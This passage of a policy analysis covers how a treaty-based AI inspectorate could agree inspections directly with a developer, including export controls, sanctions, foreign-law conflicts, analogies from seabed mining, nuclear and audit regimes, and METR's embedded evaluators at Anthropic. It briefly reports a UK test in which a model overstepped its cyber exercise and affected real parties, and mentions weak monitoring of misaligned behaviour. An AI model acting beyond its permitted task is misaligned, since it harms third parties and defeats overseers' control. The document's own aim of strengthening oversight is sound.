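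A lawsuit by the developer is unlikely to achieve much. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging government agencies, so a company usually has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It might argue that the government was restricting its speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, though he thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. A developer that shows weights privately to a few inspectors probably has a weaker claim than one that wants to publish them. Most courts would also take longer to rule than the June order lasted, which was less than three weeks.

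### Classified work, foreign agents and sanctions

Many AI companies want defence contracts. A firm that handles classified information needs a security clearance for its facilities, and the government can suspend the clearance if foreign ownership, control or influence puts the information at risk. A firm counts as being under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to decide management matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Cleared firms also have to declare agreements with foreign persons.

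The developer would therefore have to tell the Pentagon about its agreement with the inspectorate. A right to read test records and visit ordinary offices does not look like control, but a right to delay a release or shut down a training run comes much closer, particularly if the military is waiting for the model. The developer could put its classified work in a separate subsidiary with its own buildings, staff and computers, and leave that subsidiary out of the agreement. The inspectorate could not inspect the subsidiary, but a contract would probably not have given it access to military work anyway.

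The Foreign Agents Registration Act is a smaller problem than its name suggests. It requires people to register if they engage in political activity, publicity or lobbying in the United States for a foreign principal, at its request or under its control. An organisation based in Geneva can be a foreign principal. Letting inspectors into its own data centre is not lobbying, but a developer could come under the Act if it also urged Congress to join the treaty at the inspectorate's request. The agreement should state that the developer has no duty to promote the inspectorate.

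Inspectors also face a separate law that makes it a crime to act in the United States under the direction of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. An international body may not count as a foreign government, but the law is more likely to cover an inspector who is on loan from a foreign ministry and still reports to it. The inspectorate should employ its inspectors directly and forbid them to take instructions from any member state. It could also notify the Attorney General as a precaution.

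The Logan Act of 1799 forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without the US government's permission in order to influence that foreign government's conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures. An ordinary inspection contract has neither purpose. A chief executive who used the inspection talks to help twenty governments resist American trade measures would run a greater risk of prosecution, though probably still a small one. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Act, both in the nineteenth century, and no convictions.

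Sanctions would be far more damaging. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, another treaty body that the United States has not joined, and his administration later sanctioned its prosecutor and several of its judges. Americans may not normally provide services to people on the sanctions list, so if the President added the inspectorate's director-general, the developer might be unable to carry out the agreement at all. The dispute with the court was over investigations of Americans and Israelis, and nothing comparable has happened over AI. Still, the President could impose such sanctions without a new vote in Congress.

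### Chinese law and international bodies

A Chinese developer that signed the same agreement would first have to consider the Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The law on personal information contains a similar ban. It is unclear whether an inspectorate created by treaty among twenty states counts as a "foreign" judicial or law enforcement body, and the text of the ban does not mention international organisations. A developer could argue that the legislature would have mentioned them if it had meant to include them, as it did in a 2018 law on assistance in criminal cases, but relying on that argument would be risky.

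Other Chinese laws are less open to dispute, and they apply whether the inspectors work for one foreign government or several. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and it lets officials classify information. Since 2023, the counter-espionage law has covered other documents and data that concern national security and interests, as well as state secrets, and it refers to foreign institutions and organisations as well as governments. The export control law covers the transfer of controlled items, including technical data, to foreign organisations.

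China also has a list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 the government added several kinds of AI to it, including technology for personalised recommendations, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell. The rules apply to transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation. An inspection might count as technical cooperation if inspectors learn how a model works, but probably not if they only see test scores.

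In practice, a Chinese developer would ask its government before signing. These laws are worded broadly enough for officials to object to almost any inspection they dislike, and Beijing relied on similar concerns when it kept American audit inspectors out for years. An American developer is more likely to find that the law allows something its government opposes.

### Laws against collecting evidence for foreigners

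The inspectorate also has to consider the law of the state where it is based. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code makes it a crime to perform official acts on Swiss soil for a foreign state or other foreign organisation without permission. Swiss courts treat much evidence-gathering as an official act. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had collected client files in Switzerland and given them to the US Justice Department. The firm had cooperated willingly, but the files also concerned its clients.

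If the inspectors want to interview a few of the developer's engineers in Zurich, the developer's consent may not satisfy Article 271. The founders can solve this by having Switzerland authorise the inspectorate's work in the seat agreement. The authorisation should mention interviews and the copying of records, and it should cover company staff who help. It should not cover collecting evidence for a member state's own prosecutions. The seat agreement should also address Article 273, which punishes people who reveal Swiss business secrets to foreign bodies, if the developer's records contain the secrets of a Swiss customer or supplier.

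France has had a comparable law since 1968. It restricts passing sensitive economic and technical information to foreign public authorities, and passing any economic or technical information meant as evidence in foreign proceedings. Treaties override the law. If France joined the inspectorate and the treaty clearly covered inspections by agreement, a French developer such as Mistral could cooperate with much less risk.

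### Why a government might object, and what can be said in reply

Governments have some good reasons to want control over these inspections. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Mythos 5. The testers asked the model to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A US official could reasonably doubt that a new international body would be more careful than the best-funded testers in any government.

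American testers could make the same mistake, so the incident is a reason to run dangerous tests on sealed networks. The Institute no longer enables internet access by default, and the developer could insist that all such tests take place on its own isolated machines. The White House has a better case for securing American systems first, because a model that finds software flaws gives everyone who has it an advantage over those who have not yet fixed them. But that justifies delaying inspectors' access by some weeks, not denying it permanently.

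Trade secrets are a harder case. A developer can be expected to guard its own secrets, but it considers only its own losses when deciding what to show inspectors. If a leaked training method helped a hostile army, the rest of the country would suffer too. A government can therefore reasonably demand stricter precautions than the company would choose, even if the company is content to show inspectors its secrets. Most of what inspectors need, such as test records and chip counts, reveals little about how to train a better model, so strict precautions need not prevent useful inspections.

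A home government will also consider the inspectors' nationalities. If China or Russia joined the inspectorate, their nationals could apply for jobs there, and their intelligence services would see an opportunity to spy. Arms control bodies deal with this by letting a state refuse individual inspectors, and a contract can give the developer the same right. Deemed export rules already depend on nationality, so the developer would need to know each inspector's citizenship in any case. Refusals would not remove the risk entirely, because allies spy on each other too. And if refusals leave a team made up entirely of Europeans, fewer people in Beijing will believe the inspectorate's findings.

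The objection about democracy seems to me the most serious of these in principle, and it does not depend on anyone leaking anything.

One objection to direct agreements is that voters elect a government, not a developer's chief executive, to decide which international commitments the country accepts. If the United States has decided not to join an inspectorate, a company that effectively joins it weakens that decision. However, firms often make binding agreements with foreign public bodies, as contractors do when they accept World Bank audits. A developer that agrees to inspections also gives up only its own right to keep inspectors out. The objection is stronger when an agreement lets the inspectorate decide what the developer may build or release.

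The same argument counts against some of what the White House did. Congress can debate a statute and a court can review an order, but voters cannot easily judge a private request to two companies or a framework that the government will not publish, so a government that cares about democratic control should say publicly what it forbids.

Blocking access also has a downside. A second article in Lawfare argues that the June order damaged foreign users' trust in American AI and that this trust will be hard to rebuild, even though Commerce reversed the order. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". An inspection report from a body that foreign customers trust might help American companies win some of them back, which gives Washington a commercial reason to allow the inspection.

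### How far the American position has moved

In 2025 the United States openly opposed international oversight of AI. It declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February. In September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A day earlier Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, but that plan did not include letting a treaty body check AI itself.

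The President's language had changed little by the autumn of 2026, when, according to Kommersant, he said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. But his administration's conduct did change. On 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and the news about the British testers came two days later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety efforts.

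The change in US policy is narrow. After lobbying by a close ally, Washington agreed that the ally's government could test models under a voluntary arrangement, but it did not accept a right of inspection for anyone. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation, and Butcher expected a fight over it. The Geneva inspectorate should assume that the US administration would tolerate visits about safety testing more readily than anything resembling control, and that it could change its position within a month.

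### What the developer could show without a licence

The table applies the rules of December 2026 to the invented developer. It assumes that the inspectors are citizens of friendly countries, that the models are not designed for military use, and that Commerce has not sent the developer a letter. Nearly every row would need a separate check for inspectors from countries under American arms embargoes. The answers are a starting point for the developer's lawyers, who would still have to classify the actual material.

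| What inspectors would see | Does the developer need a licence? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports and system cards | No | Very little, because published information is generally outside the regulations |
| Safety policies, test schedules and staff interviews in London | Usually not | An employee explains controlled technology |
| Test scores and incident records | Usually not | The records contain working attack methods or weapons information |
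| Answers from a model that inspectors query from Geneva | No, under Commerce's opinions of 2009 to 2014 | A letter like the one of June 2026 |
| Answers from a model before its release | The same as for a released model | A White House request to wait, which is not law |
| Chips and cameras in the Texas data centres | Usually not, if inspectors only look and count | A supplier explains how to design or make the chips |
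| Training code and methods, on a screen in Texas | Often not, but showing them is a deemed export | The code contains technology on the control list |
| The same code on a computer in London | Often not, but American rules still apply to it | The inspector is not British, so the developer must also check the rules for the inspector's own country |
| A copy of the model weights in Geneva | Probably not since 19 November 2026, though sending it is an export | A new rule, a letter, or another entry on the control list |
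| Military versions of a model | Yes, if they contain defence technical data | Classified versions need government permission to disclose, and an export licence is not enough |

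## Ways to bring the home government in

The Geneva inspectorate could see much of what it wants without an American licence, but the US government could still halt an inspection with a letter from the Commerce Department or a request from the White House. The developer and the inspectorate can reduce that risk by giving the government a role in their agreement. That would also give the government a say in inspections it has shown little wish to support, so the parties have to decide how large a role to offer.

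### Seven degrees of involvement

The options below run from the least say to the most.

| Arrangement | What the US government would do | Could it stop a visit under the agreement? | What it would promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Find out from someone else | No | Nothing |
| Notice | Receive the text and the dates of visits | No | Nothing |
| Letter of no objection | Write that it does not object to listed inspections | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing the letter | Very little that binds it |
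| Observer | Send an official along on visits | Briefly, by raising a problem on the spot | To keep what the official sees confidential |
| Sponsorship | Formally back the company's contract and supervise the company | Yes, by ending its backing | To make the company comply |
| Three-party agreement | Sign beside the company and the inspectorate | Usually, depending on the text | Visas, licences and protection for inspectors |
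| State-level agreement with a company contract beneath it | Settle the main terms with the inspectorate first | Yes, for anything it left out | The same, as an obligation to the inspectorate's members |

The third column covers only rights under the agreement. The government keeps its ordinary powers over exports, security clearances and sanctions, whatever the parties agree to.

Signing without telling the home government is the fastest option, but it isn't available to developers with classified work, who must declare agreements with foreign persons. Other developers could keep the agreement from the government for a while, but a foreign inspector needs a visa or travel authorisation to visit Texas, and an airport officer is likely to ask the purpose of the visit.

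A letter of no objection would resemble documents the government already issues. The Commerce Department tells exporters how it classifies an item, and the Justice Department gives opinions on whether a planned activity requires registration as a foreign agent. The developer could ask for both and attach them to a broader letter from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The President could still change course, but a prosecutor would find it hard to argue that the developer had wilfully broken export rules, and an official who wanted to end the inspections would have to withdraw a written statement.

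The home government could send observers on inspections, as the United States does at chemical plants, where a Commerce Department team accompanies the OPCW's inspectors. In a data centre, an observer could settle a dispute about controlled technology within minutes, while an exchange of letters might take weeks. But engineers may say less about a skipped safety test with a federal official in the room, so observers should stay out of interviews.

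Sponsorship and state-level agreements are harder to judge in the abstract. Companies and governments have tried both, with mixed results.

### Seabed miners and their sponsors

The floor of the Pacific holds nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese in lumps called nodules. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the seabed beyond national waters, known as the Area, is the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining there. It contracts directly with companies as well as with states, and by July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

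A company can apply only if a state that has joined the convention sponsors it. The company must have that state's nationality or be under the effective control of the state or its nationals. The sponsor issues a certificate but does not sign the contract. If the sponsor later withdraws, the company has a limited time to find another before it loses its rights.

The standard contract gives the Authority's inspectors access to the ships and installations that the contractor uses for exploration, along with their logs, equipment and records. The Authority must give reasonable notice, and the crew must help inspectors board safely. In practice the Authority has relied heavily on contractors' annual reports. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says that governments were still negotiating the rules for mining itself, and that African members wanted standards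 on inspection and remote monitoring before anyone applies to mine.

A sponsor's duties were unclear when Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, considered what an accident might cost it. Nauru prompted the Authority's governing Council to ask for a legal opinion. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges in Hamburg, gave a unanimous one in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The judges held that a sponsor must do its best to make its company comply, but does not have to guarantee that the company will. A contract with the company isn't enough, so the sponsor needs laws and officials who enforce them. It also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions when the science is uncertain. A sponsor that meets these duties does not pay for damage its company causes, even if the company cannot pay.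 The judges applied the same standard to rich and poor states, because otherwise companies would look for the most lenient sponsor.

Under the convention, the contract is governed by its own terms, the Authority's rules, the convention itself and other compatible rules of international law, not by any country's contract law. A company can sue the Authority before the Chamber, which it cannot do at the International Court of Justice. Either side can instead take a dispute about the contract's meaning to commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer questions about the convention to the Chamber. The Chamber cannot review how the Authority uses its discretion. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court. The Authority is liable if its staff leak a contractor's industrial secrets, which is better protection than chemical firms have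 against leaks by the OPCW.

The arrangement is about as complete as an AI developer could want, but the United States never joined the convention, and one of the Authority's contractors has an American sister company.

### The Metals Company's second route

Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, signed a 15-year exploration contract with the Authority in July 2011, with Nauru as its sponsor. Tonga sponsors another subsidiary. In March 2025 the group announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under US law. A month later President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier, including in international waters (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international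 law.

The Authority had no contract with the American subsidiary, so it turned to its own contractors. In July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into whether they were breaking their obligations "directly or indirectly", in effect by helping someone mine outside the convention. All 21 contractors said they had nothing to report, and NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority sent NORI three more questions, including whether it had shared exploration data with anyone outside its contract. According to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, did not get it, and sued the Authority in June. This was the first contested case brought to the Chamber.

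On 18 July the judges declined NORI's request to suspend the inquiry, but they ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). Two days later the International Seabed Authority (2026) extended NORI's contract by five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) explains that NORI had met the criteria for renewal, and several governments insisted that the extension would not prejudge the inquiry. The Council gave its experts until the end of its next annual session, likely mid-2027, to supply the information NORI had asked for. That would be two years after the inquiry began.

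The American application has moved faster. In July the US delegation told the Council that the United States had so far only announced that it had received applications. By the end of September the responsible agency had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, and conservation groups had sued over the lack of public documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision had been made public by early December.

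Nauru did not object to any of this. It sent its vice-president to speak at the hearing in Hamburg over the Authority's protest, and the Chamber confirmed that a sponsor has a right to take part. PINA reports that Nauru's government later presented the order as a ruling in NORI's favour. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, alleges that a sponsorship agreement revised in May 2025 already allowed for mining outside the convention. Whether or not that is right, a small state that expects income from one company has reasons to defend it as well as supervise it.

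The invented developer could try something similar. If the United Kingdom were one of the twenty members, it could sponsor the developer's London subsidiary, and the British government would then back inspectors' access to that office. But the training runs would still happen in Texas, under a different company and government. The Authority has the same problem with NORI. Greenpeace told the Council that data from NORI's exploration had gone directly into the American application, and the Authority could only find out by asking NORI. Governments are still debating whether the future mining rules should require parent companies to provide statements of liability. An AI agreement should bind the parent company from the start, whichever government sponsors the subsidiary.

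Sponsorship also depends on members offering something that a company cannot get elsewhere. The Authority offers exclusive rights that 172 states and the European Union recognise, but an American permit may be enough for a company that can sell its metals in the United States. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that leaving the shared regime does not free anyone from responsibility, because customary law on pollution still binds non-members and responsibility then concentrates on the state that grants the licence. AI has no comparable customary law, so if the US government encouraged a developer to drop the inspectorate, other governments would have much weaker legal grounds for objecting.

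### A uranium store with two agreements

In the Kazakh case, the state agreed first. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material in ordinary reactor fuel, for countries that lose their supply for reasons they cannot control. Its governing board approved the reserve in December 2010. On 27 August 2015, the agency signed a host agreement with Kazakhstan and a separate contract with the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which stores the uranium. The storage building opened two years later, and the uranium arrived in late 2019.

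Each agreement covers what its signatory controls. Kazakhstan's agreement covers the agency's legal status and immunities, the rules on safety and security, and the movement of uranium through its territory. In the other agreement, the plant undertakes to look after the cylinders in return for payment. The plant could not have granted immunities, and the government did not need to negotiate the storage terms. The agency also needed transit agreements with Russia and China. A developer with data centres in several countries might similarly need more than one state-level agreement.

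A drafter would choose this arrangement if every government were willing. Kazakhstan volunteered to host the bank, and it controls the company that owns most of the plant, so neither the government nor the plant was likely to consent to something the other opposed. The bank is therefore a good model for dividing up the promises, but it is no evidence of how a contract would work if the state were unwilling.

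A more relevant offer came from the United States, which signed an agreement in 1977 that let the IAEA choose plants to inspect from a list of American civilian facilities. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty to accept IAEA safeguards. It left out facilities with direct national security significance and could change the list. An AI version might list civilian data centres and exclude military ones. However, the nuclear agreement took three years to come into force, and the United States had helped to found the IAEA.

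### Chinese auditors and American inspectors

China's long refusal to admit American audit inspectors is the best evidence of how much a company's acceptance of inspection matters when its government objects. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate auditors. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States has to register with the board and accept inspection. Chinese firms registered because their clients wanted American investors. Registration was supposed to include written consent to cooperate, but the board let foreign firms omit the consent if their own country's law prevented them from giving it.

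Chinese law kept the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from carrying out ordinary inspections of audit firms in China. Rules from 2009 required audit papers for overseas listings to stay on the mainland. The board kept asking for access, and a 2013 memorandum let it request documents for enforcement cases, but it complained that it received too little and it still couldn't carry out ordinary inspections. A revised securities law that took effect in March 2020 barred foreign regulators from collecting evidence in China directly and required firms to get permission before sending securities documents abroad.

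The disagreement hurt the firms. In January 2014 an American administrative judge suspended the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for six months because they had withheld audit papers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He had little sympathy with their argument that Chinese law prevented them from complying, since they had taken on American work knowing about the conflict. The firms appealed, and in 2015 they settled for $500,000 each. The SEC obtained some documents through the case, but inspectors were still not allowed in.

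Congress then threatened the auditors' clients with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, which would end American trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the board formally found that it could not fully inspect any audit firm in mainland China or Hong Kong, which began the three-year count for more than 200 companies.

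On 26 August 2022 the board signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete, unredacted audit papers and interview anyone involved. More than thirty staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and PwC in Hong Kong. In December the board withdrew its finding, and two weeks later Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The inspection reports, published in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

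By 2025, the access had lasted through several rounds of trade conflict, and the board still had not restored its finding. The board can restore it whenever China obstructs an inspection.

For nearly twenty years, registration had given the board a claim against the firms but no access to their papers. The claim was still useful because American officials could penalise firms that had chosen to work under American rules. But fining an auditor could not change Chinese law, and the Chinese government acted only once Chinese companies stood to lose access to the world's largest stock market. Even then, it may have protected what it cared about most, since five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced two weeks before the protocol that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

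The Geneva inspectorate has no stock exchange from which to bar uninspected developers. Its members could close their markets to those developers, but Washington might impose tariffs before agreeing to an inspection protocol. If Washington did agree to inspections, it would probably keep military models out of them, as Beijing may have kept out its state companies.

The protocol's terms are worth copying in any case. The government approved the arrangement as a whole, and the inspectors kept the right to choose what they examined. If Chinese officials had approved each audit separately, they could have steered inspectors towards the files with the fewest problems.

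### Whether to go round the government

Speed is the most obvious reason to leave the government out. The uranium bank took nearly five years to go from a board decision to a host agreement, and the audit board waited much longer. Asking also risks a refusal, and a developer that went ahead after one would be openly defying its government, whereas a developer that never asked can say it saw no legal obstacle.

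Independence from the home government could also make inspections more credible abroad, since people in Brazil or India may doubt a clean report on an American model if the American government decided what the inspectors saw. The WHO inspects medicine makers without their governments' approval, though those governments have little reason to object.

Including the home government makes access lawful where a licence is necessary. It also lowers the risk for individual inspectors, who would otherwise rely on a company's permission and their own lawyers, and gives both sides someone to talk to when a problem arises. British officials recovered their testers' access to American models within weeks because they could lobby officials in Washington. The inspectorate should establish a similar contact in advance.

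The value of a durable agreement depends on what the inspectorate is trying to do. As a made-up example, suppose the government had a 5% chance each month of finding an unannounced agreement and stopping it. The agreement would have a 46% chance of ending within a year and an 84% chance of ending within three. Inspectors who want to run one set of tests before one release might accept those odds and finish before anyone objects. But if they want to account for every chip in a Texas data centre over three years, they would probably lose access midway, and the gap in their records would spoil much of their earlier work.

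A government left out of the agreement would in practice still have a veto, but would use it later, after the inspectors have come to depend on access and perhaps after a minister has embarrassed the White House by mentioning the arrangement in a speech. Avoiding a veto is the strongest argument for bypassing the state, but it is a weak one for a developer with defence contracts and models that Washington already watches. The argument is stronger for a small developer whose government has no interest in AI, but inspectors would have less reason to visit.

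### What the invented developer should do

The developer should notify the US government of the whole agreement before signing, and get a letter of no objection before inspectors enter the Texas data centres or test an unreleased model. Inspections in London and tests of released models can begin without this letter, once lawyers have cleared the material for export.

This split follows what Washington has objected to so far. In September the White House asked companies to hold back new models, and the June letter cut off access to two especially capable ones. Nobody in the administration is known to have objected to a foreign official reading a safety policy in London. Under the split, the inspectorate would have some access within weeks and could show that it keeps secrets before asking for anything more sensitive. If it waited for permission on everything, an official who disliked the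 idea could block all access by not answering a letter.

The request for the letter should be narrow, listing the sites, the kinds of test, the inspectors' nationalities and the precautions against leaks, and asking for no objection for a fixed period, perhaps a year. Letting six named people count chips and read test logs under supervision is a fairly ordinary thing for an official to approve, while a request to approve "international inspection of American AI" would invite a political answer. The developer should invite the government to send an observer on Texas visits, and the visits should go ahead if the observer does not turn up.

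The letter should cover a programme of visits and let the inspectors choose the records, as the audit protocol did. It should also name the office that can withdraw it and require withdrawal to be in writing. If the government refuses to limit itself in this way, the developer and the inspectorate can at least agree between themselves that only a written objection from a named office suspends a visit. That would protect them against a casual phone call better than having no rule on objections.

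Formal sponsorship would help the inspectorate much more, because the government would have to make the developer comply. But the United States would have to accept duties towards a body it has declined to join, and a weaker sponsor with no legal power in Texas would repeat the Authority's difficulty with NORI. A three-party agreement has the same political problem, and the federal official who signed it could promise only what existing law allows. An intergovernmental agreement is the best long-term arrangement. The developer's contract should let the parties bring it under such an agreement if Washington changes its mind, without negotiating access again.

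The government may refuse the letter. The developer should then keep the London and released-model inspections going, and the inspectorate should state in every report that it has not inspected the Texas sites. Buyers in the twenty member states could then decide how far to trust a developer whose main data centres remain closed to inspectors. Such limited access would be a poor result, but disclosing it would be more honest than implying wider access. The developer would also have a commercial reason to ask Washington again the following year.

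## Writing the access terms

A letter of no objection from Washington would let inspectors into the Texas data centres, but the contract would determine what they could see there. AI companies rarely publish their contracts with evaluators. The best-documented terms are those of METR, the non-profit evaluator, which has had a team working inside Anthropic since October 2026.

### METR's access at Anthropic

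Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, wrote that the evaluators would have desks and badges and could publish key findings without editorial control, including "the access they received or didn't receive".

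Anthropic published the details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the terms most fully. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps their work from its other staff. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic says it withholds architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and because these details are risky to leak but seldom matter for assessing risk. It can still share them with special internal approval.

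Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what to show evaluators for a narrow study, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in set categories. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has reached it. METR can publish its opinion of a redaction, but Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into one of the categories.

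On 5 November METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

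Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

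The study does not cleanly test the October terms, because it began two months before Anthropic announced them and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only set categories. The subject probably influenced Anthropic's redactions more than the wording of the terms did. On 20 October METR had published a review of misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models under terms that let the company veto the whole document, and Anthropic removed nothing. But evidence about the speed of a company's research is much more useful to its competitors than evidence about misaligned behaviour.

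Anthropic had a serious reason for refusing the committee, since publishing the evidence might have sped up the race that worried the committee. But a second expert, independent of both METR and Anthropic, could have read the unpublished evidence on Anthropic's premises and stated publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions. The Geneva inspectorate's agreement should provide for such an expert from the start.

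### Claims, systems and people

The agreement should begin with a numbered list of the claims that inspectors will check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. "We test our models thoroughly," for example, would give inspectors nothing specific to check. The Delaware developer could instead state that it runs the tests listed in an annex on the exact model it is about to release, and that a named officer signs the results.

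However, a developer that writes the list can leave out anything it doesn't want to discuss. Amodei has admitted of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. The inspectorate could reserve a fifth of its time for questions it chooses itself.

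Both sides should also agree on how much confidence a report can give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess the whole company. At level 4 they could rule out serious deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

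These levels describe how far to trust a conclusion, while Anthropic's tiers describe what an evaluator may see and publish. METR's employee-like access looks closest to level 2. An evaluator on Anthropic's lowest tier, who sees only what the company selects, could hardly get beyond level 1. The inspectorate should aim for level 2 and print the level it reached on the first page of every report, so that ministers don't mistake "we found no breach" for proof that the developer is hiding nothing.

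The agreement has to cover models that only the developer's staff use, because these models can cause harm before release. It should also cover the software around a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Inspectors who test the model alone might underestimate what it can do with that software.

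Incident logs and monitoring alerts can reveal more than new tests. For the October review, METR's staff read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, which included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 reports that this persuaded them that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. 春夏冬 also describes a review in which SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received 110 extra pages and got answers to more than 70 follow-up questions in two months. The contract should set a deadline for such answers, since a slow reply can use up a whole visit.

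Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The inspectorate should go further and ask for private interviews, with no manager present, and a promise not to punish employees for what they say. It should also limit the exclusion for legal privilege, because a developer could have its lawyers run the inquiry into an accident and then call the entire file privileged. The contract can protect the lawyers' advice and still give inspectors the logs.

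### Notice and nationality

Treaty inspectors often give only hours or days of notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW gives 48 hours' notice before routine visits to some plants and five days' notice for others. IAEA inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice, if the state has accepted the agency's additional protocol.

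The right notice period for an AI developer depends on what the developer could change before inspectors arrive. A developer would struggle to move 100,000 chips in ten days without leaving traces, so ten days' notice does little harm to a chip count. But it could stop a forbidden training run or edit a log within minutes, so even two hours' notice would be too long. To check logs, inspectors need hashes sent automatically to Geneva every day, plus a few short-notice visits to confirm that the logging works.

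The inspectorate should choose which inspectors visit. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state has 30 days to reject people on the OPCW's list of inspectors, but it cannot remove a listed inspector from a team once it has received notice of an inspection. A contract can copy both rules. It also needs to limit how many people the developer can reject, or the developer could keep refusing inspectors until only the friendliest were left.

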